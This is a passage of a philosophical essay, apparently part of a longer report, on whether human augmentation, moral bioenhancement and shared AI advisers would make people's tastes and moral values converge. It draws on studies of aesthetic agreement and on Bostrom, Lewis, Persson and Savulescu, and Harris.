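People's tastes differ more in art than in faces. Leder, Goller and colleagues (2016), in *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation*, found that private taste made up about 75 per cent of taste in abstract paintings, compared with 40 per cent for faces. They also asked half of the participants to judge how much other people would like each picture. This instruction affected ratings of paintings less than ratings of faces, perhaps because people had little idea of a common standard for abstract art.

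Edward Vessel and colleagues (2018) found that people agreed a good deal about images of faces and natural landscapes, but much less about artworks and the outsides and insides of buildings. In a second experiment, the same people rated both landscapes and the outsides of buildings. Their own ratings were equally consistent for both, but they agreed with one another more about the landscapes. Vessel and colleagues suggest that faces and landscapes have mattered to everyone in similar ways, whereas people bring different experiences to buildings and art.

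Experience seems to shape taste even in faces. Laura Germine and colleagues (2015) asked 547 pairs of identical twins and 214 pairs of same-sex fraternal twins to rate the attractiveness of 200 faces. Identical twins agreed with each other only slightly more than fraternal twins did, which suggests that genes explain little of why people's tastes differ. Most of the difference came from experiences that even twins in the same family did not share.

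These results fit Hume's view that people share some responses, but suggest that taste is much more personal than he thought. They also suggest that raising everyone's intelligence would leave a large source of difference in taste, because augmented people would still meet different faces and hear different music as children. If their lives became more varied, their tastes might too.

### What finer perception would do

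These studies mostly tested people without special training, and Hume expected agreement only among good judges. Finer perception might unite judges, because they would all be responding to the whole work, or it might give them more to disagree about. A simple model shows how either could happen.

Suppose Carla and Dev judge string quartets by a large number of separate features. Let s be how similarly they respond to a feature when both notice it, where 1 means identically and 0 means that their responses are unrelated. If each notices a random fraction p of the features, the correlation between their overall judgments is roughly:

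p × s

If s is 0.6, their judgments correlate at 0.3 when each hears half the features and at 0.6 when each hears all of them. Finer perception makes their judgments more alike, but the correlation cannot exceed s.

Suppose Carla and Dev respond alike to obvious features, such as tempo, with an s of 0.8, but very differently to subtle ones, such as how the cello answers the violin, with an s of 0.2. If both hear only the obvious features, their judgments correlate at 0.8. If augmentation lets both hear everything, and the subtle features matter as much as the obvious ones, the correlation falls to 0.5. So the effect of finer perception on agreement depends on whether people respond alike to the features they currently miss.

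In *Warm, lively, rough?*, Specker, Forster and colleagues (2020) compared 50 art history students with 50 psychology students in Vienna, two groups that should differ in what they notice. Tests confirmed that the art history students knew much more about art. Everyone rated three abstract works by Wassily Kandinsky, Joan Miró and Fritz Winter on 14 scales, in two sessions at least two days apart. The table gives the private share for some of the scales. A lower share means more agreement.

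| Scale | Psychology students | Art history students |
|---|---|---|
| Warm–cold | 31% | 37% |
| Heavy–light | 51% | 38% |
| Happy–sad | 36% | 46% |
| Passive–active | 61% | 94% |
| Dislike–like | 91% | 81% |
| Uninteresting–interesting | 98% | 95% |

The art historians agreed more than the psychologists on eight of the 14 scales and less on the other six, so neither prediction held up well. When the researchers showed only the lines from each work, without the colours, the art historians agreed more on 12 of the 14 scales. Training may have taught the art historians a common way of seeing lines that did not carry over to whole works. Both groups agreed far more on whether a work looked warm than on whether they liked it.

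The study can't support a firm conclusion about expertise. Specker and colleagues had no adequate way to calculate margins of error, and some figures changed considerably when they repeated the experiment with another 50 people without art training. The private share for happy–sad, for instance, fell from 36 to 21 per cent. Students of art history in their twenties also fall well short of Hume's true judges.

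The choice of works also matters, because people agree less when judging similar things, and the researchers deliberately picked three works that were fairly alike. Hume would not have expected much agreement about works so close in merit. A fairer test of his view would mix great paintings with poor ones, but the researchers would need a way to tell them apart without relying on the opinions they were testing.

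Augmented people might also disagree more because they would have more art to judge, including some that only they could experience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that learning to judge epic poetry doesn't qualify anyone to judge architecture, so critics have to specialise. Suppose there are 1,000 styles of art and each person masters 20 of them at random. On average, two people will have 0.4 styles in common. If augmentation lets each person master 200 styles, but artists invent enough new ones to bring the total to 10,000, two people will have an average of four in common. They would have more art to discuss together, but would still share only 2 per cent of the styles each had mastered.

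As people explored different arts, their lives might become less alike, but they might still agree as much as before about the works they all knew. Most of this variety would not be disagreement, since a critic who knows nothing about a style hasn't contradicted anyone who admires it.

### Living with different tastes

People need common rules about killing, property and promises to live together safely, but they seldom need to share a favourite composer. When two people disagree about euthanasia, one of them has to live under a law they think wrong, but people who disagree about music can each listen to what they like. Buildings are an exception, since everyone in a city has to look at its towers, and so is public money, which can pay for an opera house or a rock festival. Even then, residents can vote or take turns without thinking that the other side has done something morally wrong.

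Hume noticed a related difference in how firmly people hold the two kinds of judgment. A reader can easily imagine holding the strange beliefs of an earlier age, but finds it very hard to approve, even briefly, of conduct he considers vicious. Hume thought a person confident of his moral standard was right to resist doing so. Few people would feel the same need to protect their artistic tastes, such as a dislike of opera.

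Some people would regret it if tastes converged. The philosopher Alexander Nehamas calls a world in which everyone loves the same things "a desolate, desperate world". Riggle isn't sure what would be wrong with it if everyone's love was genuine, since every room would suit him and every song would delight him. It would be worse if most people only pretended to love what everyone else loved. But nobody worries that the world would be duller if everyone opposed torture. People who value variety in art have a reason to cultivate differences in taste, whereas they would try to resolve differences in ethics.

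The social pressure that makes moral views more alike is weaker in art, where an unusual style can make an artist famous. We should therefore expect augmented people to agree less about art than about the basic rules of a society. When critics agree about a poem, the need to cooperate can't explain their agreement, although fashion and schooling might.

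## When augmentation changes what people want

If a drug made everyone who took it love opera, critics who took it would agree about opera, but not because their judgment had improved. The arguments for and against convergence are mostly about people who think better but want the same things as before. Augmentation could also change people's motives, give them experiences nobody has had, and make them differ more from one another than they do now.

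### Choosing what to become

In *Transhumanist Values* (2003), Bostrom observes that people want to develop in different directions, and that some prefer to stay as they are. He thinks everyone should be free to choose, and cites the eugenics movement and Soviet attempts to create better people as warnings against central planning. Under his policy, people's present differences would guide what they became.

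Such choices could compound. Carla prizes contentment, so she might use an implant to feel it more easily. Once calmer, she might find the next calming change more attractive. Dev might do the same with awe. If each round of changes widened the gap between them by 10 per cent, the gap would be 2.6 times as large after ten rounds and nearly 11 times after 25. If their changes were random instead, they would separate much more slowly.

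But people also want many of the same changes. Bostrom mentions losing weight and giving up smoking, which many people want to do and can't. Plenty of people would also like to be less envious or angry, like Yudkowsky's Fred, who hopes to be free of hatred. Self-modification would therefore make people's values more alike if they mostly used it to remove faults they all recognise, but less alike if they used it to strengthen whatever makes them distinctive.

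Their choice of advisers matters too. Forethought points out that politicians appoint advisers who share their worldview, and ask them how to carry it out rather than whether it is mistaken. People might use AI in the same way. An environmentalist could ask for the best thinking about ethics on condition that it never questions the value of wilderness, and a believer could do the same to protect a religious doctrine. Forethought expects advanced AI to let each person run billions of simulated reflections. But if none of them could question the protected beliefs, the environmentalist and the believer would still disagree wherever those beliefs conflict.

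The variety of values in society could also shrink without anyone changing their mind. Forethought notes that people who care about the distant future tend to save more, so they may come to own more. Suppose two groups begin equally rich, and one group's wealth grows by 3 per cent a year and the other's by 1 per cent. The first group would own 88 per cent of the total after a century and 98 per cent after two. Most of society's resources would then serve that group's values. Those values need not be good, since people can also save for selfish or misguided ends.

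### Goods that only enhanced people can know

Bostrom thinks we may understand the concerns of people with much greater capacities no better than chimpanzees understand ours. *Human Genetic Enhancements* suggests that such people might discover values far higher than ours, such as a love stronger and more secure than any human has felt. Even if augmented people all praised such an experience, it might not be good for anyone else.

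Bostrom's answer uses a theory of value from the philosopher David Lewis. In Lewis (1999), *Dispositional theories of value*, values are roughly the things we would be disposed to value under ideal conditions. Nolan (2021), in *What Would Lewis Do?*, explains the two parts of the definition:

- To value something is to desire to desire it. A smoker who wants a cigarette but wishes she didn't want it does not value smoking in this sense.
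- The ideal conditions are those of imaginative acquaintance, in which a person knows vividly what having the thing would be like.

Bostrom adds that the person must be deliberating as clearly as possible. On this theory, something can be a value for people who have never wanted it. If a woman born deaf would want to love music if she knew what hearing it is like, then music is already one of her values, though she can't yet appreciate it. Bostrom thinks some posthuman goods may be values for us now in the same way, so people who pursued them would not have to give up their present values.

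Lewis's theory implies agreement only if people share the relevant dispositions. Lewis lists "Who are 'we'?" among the questions his definition raises. According to Nolan, the answer may depend on how widely people share their dispositions, and in the extreme case a person who calls something valuable speaks only for himself. Suppose 1,000 people acquire a new sense. Once they are fully acquainted with the experiences it provides, 900 want to want them and 100 are indifferent. If "we" means all 1,000, the experiences are not a value. If each person speaks only for himself, the experiences are a value for the 900 but not for the other 100.

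Egan (2012), in *Relativist Dispositional Theories of Value*, describes both results as unwelcome. On the first, people might differ so much that nothing is a value. On the second, people who argue about value may be talking past each other, since each means "valuable for me". Egan defends a relativist version of the theory that is meant to give them a common subject, but this would only let them really disagree, and the 100 would still be indifferent.

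A further difficulty is that augmentation can alter the dispositions the theory relies on. Lewis considered whether his theory implies that different things would have been values if we had been differently disposed, and answered, "Not quite – but it comes too close for comfort." If Carla lost her love of quiet in order to feel Dev's awe, her praise for awe would show only what the altered Carla values. Bostrom's argument depends on what the present Carla would want to want if she knew what awe feels like. If she can't know that without being altered, nobody can observe the answer.

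Some witnesses would still be more credible than others. Bostrom argues that adding capacities threatens a person's identity less than removing them, much as education can transform someone's intellectual life without making them a different person. He recommends exploring in small steps and learning from other people's experiences. If people kept their love of quiet, gained the capacity for awe, and then agreed that awe was better, Carla would have some reason to believe them, and much more than if they had all lost their love of quiet.

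A person considering augmentation would still have to choose before she could appreciate the good that was supposed to justify her choice. *Why Should We Become Posthuman* (Vaccari 2019) criticises Bostrom's case partly by examining its model of deliberation, which requires people to have reasons for the claims they endorse. Someone else's report gives her some reason, but a weaker one if that person had to change to be able to give it.

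### Drugs for altruism and justice

Some philosophers want to change motives on purpose. Persson and Savulescu (2011), in *Getting Moral Enhancement Right*, argue that human moral psychology evolved for life in small groups with simple tools and is badly suited to nuclear and biological weapons. They also claim that harming people is much easier than helping them. Most drivers, for example, could kill several people on any day by steering into a crowd, but few ever have the chance to save as many. As more people gain access to powerful technology, one malicious person could do enormous damage.

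Persson and Savulescu doubt that education and greater intelligence will be enough to improve people morally, because a person can know what is right and lack the will to do it. They also think morality has improved far less than technology since the time of Confucius and Socrates. They therefore recommend research into drugs, genetic changes and other biological ways to strengthen altruism and the sense of justice. They think both traits have a biological basis, citing similarities between identical twins and evidence that women tend to be more empathetic than men. They admit that effective methods are not coming soon.

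If such methods worked, they might make people's motives converge, which higher intelligence can't guarantee. People who already agreed that they should help the poor would become more likely to do it. But stronger altruism wouldn't settle disputes between altruists. With more compassion, Anna might care more about dying patients in pain, and Ben might care more about frail patients who feel they are a burden. Both would be kinder, but they might oppose each other over euthanasia more passionately.

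People would also have to decide which dispositions to strengthen. *The ethical desirability of moral bioenhancement* (Specker, Focquaert and colleagues, 2014) reviewed 85 articles and sorted their arguments into six groups, one of which concerns whether people could agree on what moral enhancement should involve. A traditionalist might want to strengthen loyalty and respect for authority instead of impartial concern for strangers. If two societies each enhanced the traits they already admired, their values could end up further apart.

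### The freedom to do wrong

John Harris objects that this kind of enhancement threatens freedom. He often quotes Milton's line that God made humans "sufficient to have stood, though free to fall". In *Moral Blindness* (2016), he holds that being good means choosing on the basis of evidence and argument, not merely failing to do harm. He directs much of his criticism at the "God Machine", an imaginary device that Persson and Savulescu describe. It would monitor people's decisions and intervene only when someone was about to choose something seriously wrong.

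Harris rejects the defence that the machine takes nothing from people who never try to do wrong. In his example, a man whose government secretly cancels his passport loses his freedom to travel even if he never tries to leave the country. Similarly, a seriously ill person may keep a lethal dose of painkillers for reassurance, and she would lose something if the machine replaced them with sugar pills, even if she never tried to take them.

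These cases count more clearly against the machine than against changing motives. In *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason*, Persson and Savulescu (2016) say the machine would leave people with extensive freedom and that preventing harm to victims justifies its restrictions. They also say it isn't a moral enhancement, because it doesn't improve anyone's motives. *Enharrisment*, a further reply to Harris, adds that freedom must sometimes give way to other values, such as wellbeing.

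As for motives, Persson and Savulescu argued in 2011 that the objection fails on either main view of free will. If people can be free even though causes fully determine what they do, a drug that makes them do what they think right more often doesn't reduce their freedom. If people are free only because nothing fully determines their choices, the drug can't fully determine them either. A generous person who finds it unthinkable to rob a friend doesn't seem less free than a thief. *Moral Enhancement via Direct Emotion Modulation* makes the related point that people may be able to act well and still need help to resist temptation.

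The second half of the argument is weaker than the first. A drug could greatly narrow someone's choices without fully determining them, and it may matter whether she decided to take it. The argument also doesn't undermine Harris's emphasis on reasons, because people could be free and still hold a moral view for no good reason.

### What altered agreement would be evidence of

Suppose an observer gives even odds that euthanasia is permissible, then learns that a group of augmented people all think it is. How far this should move her depends on how the group came to agree. Say she thinks careful reasoners are four times as likely to reach this agreement if euthanasia is permissible as if it isn't. If the group reasoned carefully, her odds rise to 4:1, or 80 per cent. If they took a drug that makes everyone approve of euthanasia, they would have agreed whether or not it is permissible, so her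 odds stay even. An anti-realist can make the same calculation about what people would endorse after reflection, without supposing that there is a moral truth.

A drug that changes motives can still improve the evidence if it removes a distortion. A severely depressed patient may ask to die, recover with treatment, and change his mind. Doctors usually give more weight to his later view because they have independent evidence that depression makes people expect too little from the future. Such evidence is harder to find for compassion. A drug that increased compassion might help people notice suffering they had overlooked, or make them care too much about the sufferer in front of them.

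Persson and Savulescu insist that moral bioenhancement presupposes moral reasoning, so enhanced people could come to agree partly through reasoning and partly through the enhancement itself. People made more altruistic by a drug would still have to work out which charities save the most lives, and their agreement on that would be evidence about the charities. If they also agreed that distant strangers matter a great deal, this would not be the same kind of evidence, because the drug was designed to produce that agreement.

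Two tests would help show whether people agree because of reasons or because of the alteration itself. Researchers could give a second group a drug that strengthened a different respectable trait, such as reverence for life, and see whether that group agreed on the opposite conclusion. They could also present new facts. If a euthanasia law turned out to kill many patients who wanted to live, people who supported it for good reasons should reconsider. Anyone who still approved just as strongly would probably be doing so because of the drug.

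### Improving moral reasoning instead

A different proposal avoids choosing people's motives for them. Schaefer and Savulescu (2016), in *Procedural Moral Enhancement*, start from Rawls's early account of a competent moral judge, which defines competence without mentioning what the judge concludes. They recommend improving six capacities:

- logical competence, such as noticing contradictions;
- conceptual understanding, or being clear about what a moral idea covers and how strong it is;
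- empirical competence, which includes memory and knowledge of relevant facts;
- openness to changing one's mind;
- empathetic understanding of what other people experience;
- avoidance of bias, meaning the influence of irrelevant factors.

Higher intelligence would mostly help with the first three. Schaefer and Savulescu doubt that intelligence tests measure moral competence, because skill at arithmetic, for example, has little to do with most moral reasoning. They also choose empathy, which is only an understanding of what another person feels, over sympathy, because sympathy includes a wish to relieve suffering and so assumes part of an answer.

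Process and motives aren't completely separate. Openness is a kind of motivation, as Schaefer and Savulescu acknowledge, and people disagree about which factors count as biases. Someone who favours her own country may be biased or showing proper loyalty. Schaefer and Savulescu suggest that, if necessary, a factor could count as a bias only if the person affected thinks it irrelevant. This avoids imposing an answer, but a sincere nationalist and a sincere cosmopolitan would still disagree.

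Better procedure can also lead people with bad starting points to worse conclusions. In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn believes he ought to return his friend Jim to slavery, but sympathy stops him. A more consistent Huck might have turned Jim in. Schaefer and Savulescu reply that the other capacities would help him learn that the factual claims used to defend slavery are false and understand more fully what Jim stood to suffer. They add that removing a contradiction at least removes a set of beliefs that can't all be true.

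That last reply is a better argument for reliability than for agreement. Suppose 100 people in Huck's position all hold the same contradictory views. If each resolved the conflict by tossing a coin, about 50 would help Jim and 50 would turn him in, so they would agree less than before. The hope of agreement therefore rests mainly on the facts and on empathy. If these did bring people together, their agreement would mean more than agreement produced by a drug, because nobody would have chosen the conclusion in advance.

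### Many people and few advisers

People can also become more alike because they think with the same tools. Suppose everyone consults one AI system and moves a tenth of the way from their own position towards the system's. The distance between any two people's positions falls by 10 per cent, and the variance of opinion by 19 per cent, whether the system's position is wise or foolish.

Two people's views can move further apart if they use different advisers. If Anna is 30 points more liberal than Ben and each moves a tenth of the way towards the same system's position, the gap shrinks to 27 points. If each instead moves a tenth of the way towards a different system, and Anna's is 50 points more liberal than Ben's, the gap grows to 32 points.

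Experiments suggest that such influence is real. In 2023, Sebastian Krügel, Andreas Ostermaier and Matthias Uhl reported that ChatGPT gave inconsistent answers about whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. They then showed 767 Americans advice for or against the sacrifice, and people's judgments moved towards the advice they saw. Eighty per cent said they would have made the same judgment without the advice.

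In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2025), Dhruv Agarwal, Mor Naaman and Aditya Vashistha asked 118 people in India and the United States to write about subjects such as their favourite food and festival, some with an AI system that suggested how to continue. The Indian participants kept 25 per cent of the suggestions, compared with 19 per cent for the Americans, and their writing became more like the Americans'. This is evidence about how people write, which can change while their values stay the same.

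In *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues ran two experiments, with 2,582 participants in total, in which people wrote about social questions with an assistant whose suggestions favoured one side. Their own attitudes, measured afterwards, moved towards that side. Most did not notice the bias, and warning them about it did not prevent the effect.

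The researchers deliberately biased the assistant, and none of these studies followed a whole population for years. The studies do show that a shared adviser could produce some agreement without people noticing. Good arguments can also spread through a shared tool, as correct methods of arithmetic spread through a textbook. To distinguish these two sources of agreement, researchers could give half the population a system with different training. Agreement based on sound arguments should survive this change better than agreement that depended on one system's habits. *Rage against the authority machines* holds that merely conforming to advice doesn't make anyone a better moral agent, so even good advice might produce agreement without making people better judges.

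### Those who stay as they are

Bostrom wants everyone to have the opportunity to become posthuman but accepts that some will decline it. Their reasons may be connected to their values, so agreement among the augmented could be misleading. Suppose a population of 100 is evenly split over euthanasia. If 80 per cent of its supporters accept augmentation and only 20 per cent of its opponents do, the augmented group will contain 40 supporters and 10 opponents. It will be 80 per cent in favour even if augmentation hasn't changed anyone's opinion. Researchers would need to compare the same people's views before and after augmentation.

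Even if augmentation did change minds for good reasons, those reasons might not persuade anyone else. Forethought asks us to imagine explaining the importance of online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BCE. He might understand why people dislike gossip, but he would first need to learn about computers, companies that sell personal data, and governments that can search millions of messages. He might reasonably decide that we were talking nonsense. Forethought concludes that an argument that would convince someone after millions of years of reflection with greater abilities may have no effect on them in an afternoon.

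The priest could defer to the visitor, but he would need a reason to trust the visitor's moral judgment. Correctly predicting an eclipse would show that the visitor knew astronomy, but it would be little evidence of good moral judgment. Similarly, an augmented person's discoveries in medicine would not show that her moral views were sound. She might have understood more than Ben, or she might only have come to want something strange, as Carlsmith feared his enhanced self might.

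Unaugmented people would have more reason to be suspicious if the augmented agreed on a view that favoured themselves. Agar thought enhanced beings might conclude that they were entitled to sacrifice ordinary humans, though Wasserman doubted they could reach that view in good faith. An ordinary human who could not follow the argument would be wise to demand more evidence for that conclusion than for one the augmented reached against their own interests.

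People with intermediate levels of augmentation might help, since each could explain the reasons to someone slightly less able. Some arguments could become simpler as they passed down this chain, just like a difficult proof can later be simplified for a school textbook. Others might lose the step that made them convincing, and Ben would hear only a conclusion and an assurance that it follows.

Ben could still judge some of the consequences for himself. If augmented legislators permitted euthanasia, they could publish how many patients had felt pressured and guarantee that no doctor would have to take part. That might give him reason to accept living under the law while still thinking the legislators were wrong.
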